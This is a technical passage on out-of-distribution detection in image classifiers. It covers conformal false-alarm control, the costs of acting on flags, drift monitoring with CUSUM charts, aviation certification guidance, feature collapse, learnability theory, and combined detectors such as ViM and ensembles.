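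Harmless variation among familiar inputs can also change the false-alarm rate. In *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), the false-alarm rate on tissue slides differed between the validation and test sets because healthy samples stored varying amounts of glycogen. The held-out data used to set a threshold should therefore include ordinary differences between days, machines and patients.

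### Several checks at once

Adding checks adds false alarms, even when each check has a conformal threshold. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (Ali, 2026) uses three conformal checks on tabular data and notes that each threshold guarantees a limit on false alarms for its own detector, but not for all three together.

Adding the scores into one number avoids this but can hide an unfamiliar input. Magesh and colleagues give an example with two independent scores, each with mean 0 and variance 1 on familiar inputs. If OOD inputs raise one mean by 1 and lower the other by 1, the sum has the same distribution as on familiar inputs, so a check on the sum can't tell the two apart.

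Magesh and colleagues convert each score to a p-value and sort the p-values from smallest to largest. With four checks and a 5% false-alarm target, the basic version flags the input if any of these conditions holds: the smallest p-value is at most 1.25%, the second at most 2.5%, the third at most 3.75%, or the largest at most 5%. Values of 2%, 2.2%, 30% and 60% would trigger a flag because the second is below 2.5%, even though the smallest is above 1.25%. The p-values are not independent, since they all come from the same input, so Magesh and colleagues adjust the thresholds to keep a guarantee on the false-alarm rate.

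### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a hospital processes 10,000 scans, of which 100 are unfamiliar. The check accepts 95% of familiar scans and catches 60% of unfamiliar ones.

| Scans | Flagged | Accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9,900 familiar | 495 | 9,405 |
| 100 unfamiliar | 60 | 40 |
| All 10,000 | 555 | 9,445 |

Only 60 of the 555 flags (11%) are correct. Even if the check caught every unfamiliar scan, only 17% of its flags would be correct at the same false alarm rate, because familiar scans are so much more common.

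The check catches an even smaller share of the model's errors on familiar scans. If the model misreads 4% of these scans, it makes 396 errors. If flags are unrelated to those errors, the check flags about 20 of them and lets the other 376 through. If the model also misreads all 100 unfamiliar scans, the error rate is 5.0% without the check and 4.4% among the scans the check accepts.

A stricter threshold would waste less effort. Suppose that at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the check catches 40 unfamiliar scans instead of 60. It then raises 139 flags, of which 29% are correct. The hospital avoids about 400 unnecessary reviews but misses 20 more unfamiliar scans, so the choice depends on whether catching one of them is worth about 20 extra reviews.

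A hospital can also use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. For a batch of m inputs, the procedure finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most kα/m, then flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal p-values, this keeps the false discovery rate at or below α, again averaged over held-out sets.

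Flagging 60 of the 10,000 scans with a 20% target requires all 60 to have p-values of at most 0.0012. That takes at least 833 held-out scans and a check that separates the two groups far better than the one in the example. If few scans stand out that clearly, the procedure flags few or none.

Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, test the method on a standard anomaly-detection dataset. Using 1,000 held-out points and a target of 20% false flags, the check found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its flags were false. They note that versions for inputs that arrive one at a time tend to be more conservative, since they decide on each input before later p-values are available.

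### What to do with a flagged input

The right false-alarm rate depends on what happens after a flag.

Refusing to answer is the simplest response to a flagged input, and it suits cases where someone can do the task without the model. In the example, 495 familiar scans would get no output. The loss can be much larger when each output must pass several checks. Ali tested a program that suggests changes to help rejected credit applicants gain approval. It found a suggestion for 92% of applicants without checks, but for only 32% when every suggestion had to pass three checks.

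Referring the input to a person keeps the service running but takes expert time. At five minutes each, the 555 flags would take 46 hours, 41 of them on familiar scans. The reviewer must also be able to recognise the problem. A radiologist can spot a pacemaker immediately, but may see nothing wrong with a scan whose pixel values differ because of new software.

Falling back to a safe state suits machines that can't wait for a review, such as a vehicle that slows down or an aircraft that hands control to the pilot. This only helps if the fallback is safe at that moment. False alarms also add up quickly. A camera check that runs ten times a second with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Even at one false alarm in 10,000 frames, it would raise one about every 17 minutes. Requiring several suspicious frames in a row reduces false alarms but delays the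 response.

A warning shown beside the model's answer is the least burdensome way to handle a flagged input, but it also protects least because the user can ignore it. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms cause alert fatigue and erode trust in the system. If 89% of warnings are false, users have good reason to stop reading them.

A system can combine these responses by using more than one threshold. It might show a warning when the p-value is below 0.05, and withhold the answer when it is below 0.005 until a person has looked at the input.

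### Watching for drift

A threshold chosen on held-out inputs is reliable only if future familiar inputs resemble them. Scanners, software and patients change, so operators also need to monitor a deployed system's scores over time.

Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, borrowed two charts that factories use to monitor production. A three-sigma chart raises a flag when a score falls more than three standard deviations from its average on the training data. The scores were the Mahalanobis distance to the average training features and the cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. These were the best results for single images:

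| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Unfamiliar images flagged | Familiar images flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CT slices, usual orientation | CT slices, other orientations | 98.5% | 11.6% |
| Adult chest X-rays | Other types of scan | 98.4% | 0.9% |
| Adult chest X-rays | Children's chest X-rays | 85.4% | 14.9% |
| Chest X-rays, US dataset | Chest X-rays, Spanish hospital | 85.2% | 17.4% |

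The CT result is the least surprising, because the network had seen labelled examples of the other orientations in training. Three-sigma limits should flag only 0.3% of familiar images if the scores are Gaussian, but the actual rates were 3 to 60 times as high. This is probably partly because the limits were set from training data and partly because the scores don't follow a Gaussian. Setting the limits at quantiles of held-out scores would have avoided both problems.

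For drift, they tracked the average score of each day's images. A three-sigma chart is slow to notice small changes in such an average, so they also used a cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k).

Here xₜ is the day's average, μ is its normal value, and k is a small allowance, often half a standard deviation. The sum stays near zero while the daily averages are normal and grows when they stay high. It triggers an alarm when it exceeds a limit, commonly four standard deviations. A mirror-image sum detects falls in the average.

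If the daily average rises by one standard deviation, the sum grows by about half a standard deviation a day and raises an alarm after roughly nine days. A three-sigma chart would have only a 2.3% chance of raising an alarm on each of those days, so it would take about 44 days on average.

Zamzmi and colleagues simulated 60 days with 100 images a day. In the CT test, up to 1% of images were unfamiliar in the first month and 3% to 5% in the second. CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change. The three-sigma chart flagged day 34 but stayed within its limits on most later days, because a few unfamiliar images barely change the average of 100 images. When other types of scan entered a stream of chest X-rays, CUSUM raised an alarm on the first day. It also quickly detected children's X-rays among those of adults, but raised some false alarms before the change.

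All the drift in these tests was simulated, and the alarm does not identify the cause of drift. Zamzmi and colleagues did not test retraining or recalibration, so their tests give little evidence on when to refit.

A sensible first step after an alarm is to label a sample of recent inputs and measure the model's accuracy on them. If a new scanner caused the alarm and the model is still accurate on its scans, the builder can add some of them to the reference data, recompute the means and covariance, and set a new threshold from other held-out scans. If accuracy has dropped, refitting only the check would stop the alarm without correcting the errors. The builder needs to fix the model first, then refit the check after any retraining, because the features will have changed.

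Updating the reference data automatically is risky for the same reason. If the system keeps adding whatever arrives, it will come to treat a gradual change as normal.

### What aviation regulators ask

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) treats unfamiliar inputs as part of a broader question about where a system may operate. In a September 2026 paper for other aviation authorities, it suggests asking applicants to state the boundaries of the system's intended operating domain, provide evidence that covers abnormal and edge cases, and explain how they will detect and manage data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The paper sets no numerical limit on false alarms or missed inputs. EASA also asks how operators will handle alerts and overrides, and says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

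These are suggested questions for regulators, and the formal rules are still being prepared. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, it released for consultation a new draft of its technical guidance, which extends to advanced automation with little or no human intervention.

According to Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, certification guidance requires environmental conditions to be monitored during operation and checked against the training distribution. Developers define an operational design domain, such as an allowed range of altitudes, lighting and weather, and the system monitors whether it is operating within that domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to turn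 assumptions about the whole system into an operational design domain for its machine-learning part.

Checking altitude or time of day is more dependable than measuring distance in latent space, because sensors and clocks record these conditions directly. But it covers only the conditions that someone thought to list. A latent-space check can help protect against other conditions if the unfamiliar input changes the features.

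Several of Zamzmi's co-authors work at the US Food and Drug Administration centre that regulates medical devices, but their study is a proof of concept and does not set requirements for manufacturers.

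## Why an unfamiliar input can land among familiar ones

A latent-space check can detect only differences that the network's features record. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, and training does not reward it for keeping other information. If an unfamiliar input differs from the training data only in ways the network has discarded, its features resemble those of familiar inputs, and no choice of formula or threshold can expose it.

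### How a classifier loses the difference

Suppose two numbers describe each photograph of a car or a truck, one for how boxy the outline is and one for how furry the surface is. Boxiness separates the two classes. Furriness is close to zero for both, so it doesn't help tell them apart, but it would distinguish a dog from either.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, work through a linear model of this situation. Each input is x = y·a + s, where y is +1 or −1 depending on the class, a is the direction in which the classes differ, and s is variation unrelated to the class. The network computes features z = Ax, and training minimises the classification loss plus a penalty on large weights. Weights on directions perpendicular to a add to the penalty without improving the predictions, so the best A can ignore those directions altogether. If a new input differs from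 a familiar one by a shift δ perpendicular to a, then

A(x + δ) = Ax + Aδ = Ax.

A dog with a boxy outline therefore gets the features of a truck.

Researchers call this feature collapse. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) uses the term for OOD inputs whose features coincide with those of ID inputs. These OOD inputs are as far from every class mean as the ID inputs are, so they get the same density. *Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes a more extreme form, in which a layer's features shrink to a small set of values.

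Switching to another distance doesn't help, because any score computed from z alone gives inputs with the same z the same score. Confidence has the same problem because the logits are also a function of z, so an image of a dog whose features match a typical truck's gets a typical truck's confidence. An attacker can exploit this by searching for changes to an input that make its features look familiar.

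Li and colleagues produced the effect in a small experiment. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require features that tell cats from dogs. When the researchers plotted the features along the two main directions, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

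They showed that confidence can fail in a similar way, using LeNet-5, a small convolutional network trained only on cars and trucks. It labelled dogs as trucks, with confidence distributed almost exactly as it was for real trucks. The photographs were clearly of dogs, so bad labels don't explain the result.

### Training on one kind of image

Three classes of small photographs make an artificial test, but many real systems have training data that are narrow in another way. For example, all the images may come from one type of microscope or one satellite. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that a model trained on such data discards the information that identifies the domain. If every training image shows stained tissue, for instance, knowing that an image shows stained tissue doesn't help the model decide which tissue it is.

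Yang and colleagues' theorem splits an input into domain features and class features that are statistically independent of each other. It assumes ideal training, which keeps everything needed to predict the class and discards as much of the rest as possible. Under that assumption, the learned features contain no information about the domain. They acknowledge that real training doesn't discard this much, and their experiments don't directly measure how much domain information remains.

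The practical failures can still be surprising. They trained a ResNet-50 on six types of colon tissue and tested it on images that no pathologist would confuse with tissue. To catch 95% of handwritten digits, a confidence check had to reject 38% of the familiar tissue images, and a Mahalanobis check 28%. For photographs of textures, the figures were 96% and 13%. (This false-positive rate is the reverse of FPR@95, because it fixes the share of OOD images caught and counts the ID images lost.)

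The table gives their average AUROC over ten datasets, including satellite images, playing cards and plant leaves. The last row is for DINOv2 without further training on the dataset in question.

| Score | New classes, same domain | Images from other domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence, ResNet-50 | 78.3% | 87.4% |
| Nearest neighbours, ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 91.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance, ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 94.4% |
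| Nearest neighbours, DINOv2 | 65.1% | 99.6% |

DINOv2's broad features separate images from other domains almost perfectly, so the images contain plenty of evidence of the difference, and the trained classifiers' specialised features had lost some of it. But DINOv2 is worse than the classifiers at detecting a new class within the same domain, because it never learned the distinctions that matter there.

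A Mahalanobis AUROC of 94.4% is also hard to reconcile with a complete loss of information. Either the classifiers kept some information about the domain, or images from other domains also change the features that separate the classes.

The group's 2026 paper examines the geometry. It measures how many directions the features really use with the effective rank,

r = exp(−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ),

where pⱼ is direction j's share of the total variance. If the variance is spread equally over m directions, r equals m. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but the one trained on six types of colon tissue had an effective rank of 5.2. Six class means can differ along at most five directions, so the network kept little beyond what it needed to separate its classes. In six of the eight datasets, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes.

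Yang and colleagues prove that if neither familiar nor unfamiliar features extend far outside these few directions, and the two groups look alike within them, then their nearest-neighbour distances and confidence must be distributed almost identically. They argue that the Mahalanobis distance also fails, because in practice shrinkage limits how much it magnifies low-variance directions.

Their measurements suggest that the collapse is usually incomplete. In 38 of 40 training runs, unfamiliar features extended farther outside the main directions than familiar ones did. This probably explains why the Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC on other domains (91.2%) than nearest neighbours (87.4%) or confidence (81.0%).

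Effective rank is an unreliable guide to individual systems, though. In the 2025 results, catching 95% of images from other domains with the Mahalanobis distance meant rejecting 3.8% of familiar images for kidney tissue and 44.2% for photographs of rocks. Yet the kidney-tissue features had collapsed, while the rock features had not and had an effective rank about 62 times the number of classes. The rock dataset has only about 1,550 training images, fewer than the network has features, so a poor covariance estimate may partly explain the high rejection rate for rocks.

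### Measuring the overlap

Li and colleagues tried to measure how much of a check's error comes from overlapping features. They used two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, and three OOD sets: textures, plant and animal species from iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD (photographs from classes outside ImageNet's thousand classes). For each model and OOD set, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from both ID and OOD features, and tested it on held-out examples.

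A deployed check never has this advantage, so Li and colleagues treat the oracle's remaining error, 1 minus its AUROC, as error that no feature-based method can remove. On the harder sets, the oracle still confused some ID and OOD images.

Their figure only estimates that limit, since a linear oracle can miss patterns that a distance check would catch. Suppose the familiar features lie near 0 along some direction and the unfamiliar ones lie near −5 and 5 in equal numbers. A linear rule can only rank inputs in order along that direction, so its AUROC is about 0.5, while distance from 0 separates the two groups perfectly. Ranking inputs by the true density ratio p_OOD(z)/p_ID(z) would give the actual limit, but nobody knows that ratio for a real network. With hundreds of features, a linear oracle is probably a decent approximation, but the method doesn't justify the word "irreducible".

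Larger networks reduce the overlap slowly. Li and colleagues compared twelve models, up to DINOv2 ViT-G, a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. DINOv2 ViT-G still had over 5% irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD, and the best practical method did worse than the oracle.

A detector with an AUROC of 95% can still accept many unfamiliar inputs. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs both followed Gaussians with the same spread, their means would be 2.33 standard deviations apart. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar inputs would then also accept about 25% of unfamiliar ones.

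### Useful information in an unknown direction

Even when the features contain the difference, a check may fail to use it. Li and colleagues pooled the ID and OOD features, found the principal directions of the combined set, and computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256. They kept whichever number gave the highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average, and for the vision transformers it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

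The size of the gain makes sense, because every extra direction adds random variation to the score. With 1,024 Gaussian features, that variation can hide an input that lies five standard deviations out along one direction. With 32 features, the scores of familiar inputs have a standard deviation of 8, and the same input's score is about three standard deviations from their mean, as long as its unusual direction is among the 32.

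But which directions to keep depends on the unfamiliar inputs. For one vision transformer, keeping only the top 32 directions from ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but significantly worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist species. The relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to discount unhelpful directions using in-distribution data alone, but it improved detection on the vision transformers negligibly or not at all.

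Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap with a different kind of signal. The method switches off random parts of a transformer and records how the features respond, which gives 77 numbers for each input. Across 19 settings with documents, text and images, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels separated ID from OOD inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted to ID data alone matched it.

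The gap varied widely. When Balachandran withheld memos from a document classifier's training data, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of 0.937, close to the supervised classifier's 0.985. In a test with newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, every detector without OOD labels scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the supervised classifier reached 0.882.

The memo test also shows how a benchmark error can make a detector appear to fail. In the test's first version, the memos counted as OOD although the model had trained on them and the detector's reference data included them. Balachandran's detector scored 0.326, far below chance, because it correctly treated the memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the model, the score rose to 0.911. An input labeled unfamiliar may land among familiar ones because it is familiar, and it's worth ruling this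 out before attributing the failure to the features.

A builder who has examples of the OOD inputs they are worried about can test whether the problem lies in the features or the detectors. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, trains a simple linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features and compares it with 15 detectors. If the classifier's AUROC is below 0.55, the features hold no usable signal, and a different score won't help. If it is at least 0.55 and beats the detectors' average by 0.05 or more, the detectors are missing a signal that the features contain. This second diagnosis depends on how the gap is defined, since both tasks that received it lost it under a stricter definition.

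### What learning theory rules out

These experiments don't show whether a better method could always succeed. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this question mathematically. In their setup, an algorithm receives n ID examples and outputs a rule for accepting or rejecting inputs (in the full version, the rule must also classify the inputs it accepts). Detection is learnable if, as n grows, the rule's expected error approaches the lowest error available to any rule of the permitted type. This must hold for every pair of ID and OOD distributions in a specified collection.

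If a share α of the test inputs is OOD, the error is

R = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out,

where R_in is the error on ID inputs and R_out the error on OOD inputs.

The first impossibility result is that detection isn't learnable if the collection contains every possible pair of distributions, because some pairs overlap. Suppose, at the extreme, that unfamiliar inputs have exactly the same distribution as familiar ones, and let α be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. When α is below one half, the best rule accepts everything and has an error of α; when α is above one half, the best rule rejects everything and has an error of 1 − α. The lowest possible error therefore rises from 0 to one half and then falls as α increases. But the algorithm's training data don't depend on α, so it must output the same rule for every α. That rule's error is a linear function of α, so it can't equal the lowest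 possible error at every α.

Overlap causes this failure whenever the permitted rules include one that makes no errors on ID inputs and another that makes no errors on OOD inputs. A rule that accepts every input and a rule that rejects every input together meet this condition.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that detection can be learnable despite overlap if the algorithm knows α in advance. But learnable detection can still be inaccurate. In the extreme case with α = 0.1, an algorithm can learn the best rule, but that rule accepts everything and so misses every OOD input.

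The second impossibility result covers distributions that never overlap. Detection still isn't learnable if three conditions hold: the permitted rules have limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension), every input is rejected by at least one rule, and some rule accepts infinitely many inputs. This is because a finite sample can't show whether a gap between training examples belongs to the familiar distribution or to an unfamiliar one, and the collection contains pairs of distributions of both kinds.

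Fang and colleagues prove that when the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, a large enough fully connected neural network can learn to detect the unfamiliar ones if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. With that many possible images, a guarantee that applies as the sample grows without limit has little practical value.

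Fang and colleagues' positive results need extra assumptions. If the collection contains only finitely many ID distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when each ID distribution has a rule that is close to optimal against all the OOD distributions that might accompany it. Under suitable conditions, detection is also learnable if a gap of at least some fixed size separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. They identify this case with far-OOD detection and show that the nearest-neighbour method converges to the right answer there. They leave open the theory of near-OOD detection, where unfamiliar inputs may overlap with familiar ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) later extended the theory to the field's usual evaluation metrics.

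Garov and Chaudhuri proved that the absence of overlap isn't enough to make detection learnable, even when the detection rules can be arbitrarily flexible and the sample size needed can differ between distributions. If a gap of τ separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, any point within τ of a training example must be familiar, so a detector can accept those points and reject all others. This nearest-neighbour check, with k = 1 and a threshold of τ, never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms disappear as the training examples fill the familiar region. They also proved that detection is learnable without a gap if the distributions don't overlap and either the ID or the OOD densities are smooth enough.

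A latent-space check needs all these conditions to hold in latent space. Photographs of dogs and photographs of cats don't overlap as images, but their features overlapped heavily in Li and colleagues' three-class network, so the guarantees that depend on a gap no longer applied.

### Is the whole approach misspecified?

Li and colleagues conclude that using classifiers trained on ID data to find OOD inputs is "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix". A distance check tests whether an input's features are unusual, but the user wants to know whether the input came from a different source. The answers can differ no matter how much data the builder collects.

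This is right as a claim about guarantees. A builder who knows nothing about future unfamiliar inputs can't know that the features will reveal them. The dogs, the oracle and the impossibility theorems all support this, as does the finding that the best directions for detecting one OOD set are poor for another.

It is less convincing as an argument that such checks aren't useful. A smoke alarm detects smoke rather than fire, and it helps to the extent that the two occur together. For images from a different domain, what the checks measure often coincides with what their users care about, as the AUROCs of 94.4% for the Mahalanobis distance and 99.6% for DINOv2 suggest. Garov and Chaudhuri similarly note that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties that the theory's worst cases lack.

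Richer features also helped in Li and colleagues' own measurements. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR@95 of plain confidence was 77.4% for a ResNet-50 and 56.2% for DINOv2 ViT-G. On iNaturalist, the figures were 70.3% and 44.8%. They accept that extensive pretraining over many classes generally improves detection, but maintain that it doesn't remove the mismatch.

Some of the improvement may come from pretraining on the same images that later serve as out-of-distribution tests. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21k, and Li and colleagues found that networks pretrained on that collection had a much higher AUROC but almost the same ordinary accuracy. Prior exposure probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, though. Yang and colleagues tested chest X-rays because they expected DINOv2 not to have trained on such images, and it still separated them from colon tissue almost perfectly.

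One of Li and colleagues' examples is also weaker than it looks. They tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and using its confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs missed about 96% of sentence pairs from a dataset based on image captions. That dataset uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may well have answered many of those pairs correctly. Li and colleagues argue that under mild covariate shift, a model that handles the new inputs well is often preferable to one that flags them.

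The criticism is strongest for new classes that resemble the known ones. On these, DINOv2's AUROC was 65.1%, and no ResNet-50 score in the table reached 80%. Yang and colleagues consider detecting new classes within a single domain largely unsolved.

### Far away and still correct

The opposite mistake is to reject an input that the model handles well. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, studied it with radar images of ten kinds of target. They trained networks on simulated images with heavy random noise added, because this helped the networks to recognise real radar images later. They then ran a nearest-neighbour check with k = 1 and a threshold meant to reject 1% of familiar inputs. These are the ranges across four of their networks:

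| Test images | Flagged | Accuracy on flagged images | Accuracy on accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated, with noise (familiar) | 1.3–1.6% | 69–83% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 92–98% | 83–99.9% |
| Real radar, similar angles | 16–32% | 52–78% | 76–92% |
| Real radar, much higher angle | 82–96% | 25–80% | 36–100% |

The clean simulated images are the clearest case. The networks were trained only on noisy images, so the clean ones produced unusual features, although their targets were if anything easier to recognise. In one network, the check flagged 650 of 1,345 clean images, but the network had classified 639 of those correctly. The check caught 11 of the network's 12 errors and flagged about 58 correct answers for each error it caught. In another network, accuracy was higher on the flagged images (91.7%) than on the accepted ones (83.2%).

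In the same way, the Mahalanobis check in the worked example rejected the point (0.5, 1) because of a feature that the classifier ignored. A prediction depends on which side of the class boundaries the features fall on, and they can move a long way without crossing one.

On real radar images from similar angles, the flags were more informative. Accuracy was 10 to 24 points lower on flagged images than on accepted ones, but every network still labeled more than half of its flagged images correctly. At the much higher angle, the network that flagged the most images (95.6%) was also the most accurate (80.7%), though this set had only 114 images.

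Rainey and colleagues also tested whether, among all 50 networks they had trained, those that accepted more of a dataset were more accurate on it. The correlation was statistically significant for only one of the four radar datasets, the real images from similar angles, and it was modest, at 0.30 to 0.36. The check did flag every photograph of a household object and every image of pure noise.

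## Combining the distance with other signals or changing the training

A distance check can fail because it uses the features poorly or because the features lack the information it needs. Adding another signal may help when the check uses the features poorly. When the information is missing, the check needs different features, which means training the model differently or running another network alongside it.

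### Adding the distance to the logits

In the worked example, the distance check caught an outlier that the classifier was sure about, while low confidence marked an ambiguous point that the distance check accepted. Virtual-logit matching merges the two signals into one score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) set out the calculation in *ViM*:

1. Shift the origin of the latent space so that the constants bₖ drop out of the logits.
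2. Find the D principal directions of the training features, measured from this origin. D is 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and 512 for smaller ones.
3. Take the part of the new input's feature vector that lies outside those directions. This is the residual r.
4. Multiply its length by a constant α to get a "virtual logit", l₀ = α‖r‖. The constant makes the average virtual logit on training images equal to their average largest logit.
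5. Add l₀ to the real logits as if it belonged to an extra class, and apply softmax. The probability of the extra class is the score.

If an image has one large logit of 10 and a virtual logit of 12, its score is 0.88. With a virtual logit of 8, the score falls to 0.12. Ranking inputs by this score is the same as ranking them by

α‖r‖ − log Σ exp(lₖ),

so a long residual makes an input look unfamiliar and large logits make it look familiar. The two can cancel out. If a familiar image has a virtual logit of 9 and a largest logit of 10, making its feature vector five times as long changes these to 45 and 50. The image then looks even more familiar, although a plain distance check would reject it.

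These are the AUROCs for a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. OpenImage-O is a varied set of 17,632 hand-checked photographs, and ImageNet-O contains images selected because they fool detectors.

| Score | Textures | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-O | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logits only (energy) | 81.1% | 84.5% | 84.8% | 63.6% | 78.5% |
| Residual only | 97.7% | 76.8% | 80.6% | 81.6% | 84.1% |
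| Mahalanobis distance | 97.3% | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.4% | 86.6% |
| ViM | 98.9% | 89.3% | 91.5% | 83.9% | 90.9% |

ViM beats both of its components on every set. It did worst relative to other methods on iNaturalist, where two scores not shown in the table beat it (93.0% and 91.5%). The iNaturalist images had the shortest residuals of the four sets, so the virtual logit contributed less. With a vision transformer pretrained on a larger collection, ViM's average lead over the Mahalanobis distance shrank to 0.2 points.

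To test whether combining signals helps in general, Li and colleagues standardised the Mahalanobis distance and the softmax confidence and added them. On textures, the sum did better than either score alone for some networks. On iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD it had no clear advantage. ViM was also inconsistent. With vision transformers on ImageNet-OOD, it was at best negligibly better than the plain Mahalanobis distance. A sum helps only if the two scores miss different inputs, and both miss an unfamiliar input when its features overlap with those of familiar ones.

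A signal from outside the classifier may add more. In *DBMF*, Yue, Treanor and colleagues (2026) used endoscopy images, with healthy tissue as ID data. They added a Mahalanobis distance to a score for how well each image matches text descriptions of the healthy classes. Across two networks and two datasets, the combined score's AUROC was 0.6 to 3.3 points higher than that of the better of the two scores alone. In the case with the largest gain, FPR@95 fell from 60.5% to 51.9%.

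### Asking several networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. The networks should agree on inputs like the training data but may disagree on others, because training did not constrain their answers there. Bayesian methods use a similar idea but keep a probability distribution over a network's weights.

The usual measure of disagreement uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is zero for a certain prediction and highest when all classes are equally likely. For an ensemble,

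entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement.

Suppose two networks classify an image as a cat or a dog, and one gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 while the other gives it 0.01. The average prediction is 50–50, with an entropy of 0.69. Each network's entropy is only 0.06, so disagreement accounts for the other 0.64 (after rounding). If both networks had predicted 50–50, the total would be the same but the disagreement would be zero. An ensemble can therefore distinguish an ambiguous input from one on which confident networks contradict each other.

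Li and colleagues object that disagreement between models measures uncertainty about the weights, which shrinks as the training set grows. For example, suppose y = wx plus noise with variance 1, and the training inputs have mean 0 and variance 1. After n examples, the uncertainty about w has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. At x = 50, far outside the training data, the prediction is uncertain by about 50/√n, which is 5 after 100 examples and 0.5 after 10,000. The models therefore agree more closely about this input after more training examples, even though it is just as unfamiliar.

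Li and colleagues saw this effect in a Bayesian version of a network's last layer, trained to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached that of a single ordinary model.

The argument is weaker for whole networks. If the training inputs never vary along some direction, extra examples leave the weight on that direction undetermined, and networks can still disagree there. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (*probly*, November 2026) benchmarked ensembles of ten networks on ImageNet, which has more than a million training images. Ensembling still raised far-OOD AUROC from 77.9% for one network to 82.0%. All ten networks started from the same pretrained weights, which probably limited their disagreement.

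The ensemble members need different features. When Hofman and colleagues trained ten last layers on one shared feature extractor for CIFAR-10, the disagreement among those layers had an AUROC of about 50%, the same as guessing. Disagreement among ten full networks reached 90.1% on near-OOD images and 92.8% on far-OOD images.

How disagreement is measured also matters. Hofman and colleagues reused the same ten CIFAR-10 networks but recorded the lowest and highest probability that any of them gave each class. They computed how much the entropy could vary within those ranges, which raised the AUROCs to 91.8% and 95.2%. A cruder measure, which is zero whenever all the networks choose the same label, lowered the near-OOD figure to 79.9%.

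The main drawback is the extra computation. Training an ensemble of ten networks on ImageNet took about 25 hours, compared with 3 for a single network, and every new input has to pass through all ten.

### Training the network to preserve distances

Another group of methods tries to prevent feature collapse during training. They aim to keep distances between features roughly in line with distances between inputs:

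K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂),

where f is the feature extractor and K_L and K_U are positive constants. According to *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), the lower limit keeps the features sensitive to changes in the input, which avoids collapse, while the upper limit keeps them smooth enough to generalise.

Spectral normalisation is the most common way to attempt this. After each training step, it scales down any weight matrix whose largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector, exceeds a chosen bound. On its own, this provides only the upper limit.

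The lower limit comes from residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, so that the block computes x + g(x). If g stretches distances by at most c, the triangle inequality gives

(1 − c)‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖(x₁ + g(x₁)) − (x₂ + g(x₂))‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x₁ − x₂‖.

With c below 1, two different inputs can't have the same output. But this guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.5, ten blocks could still shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size. With c above 1, the lower limit is negative and guarantees nothing. Hofman and colleagues used a bound of 6 for one of these methods.

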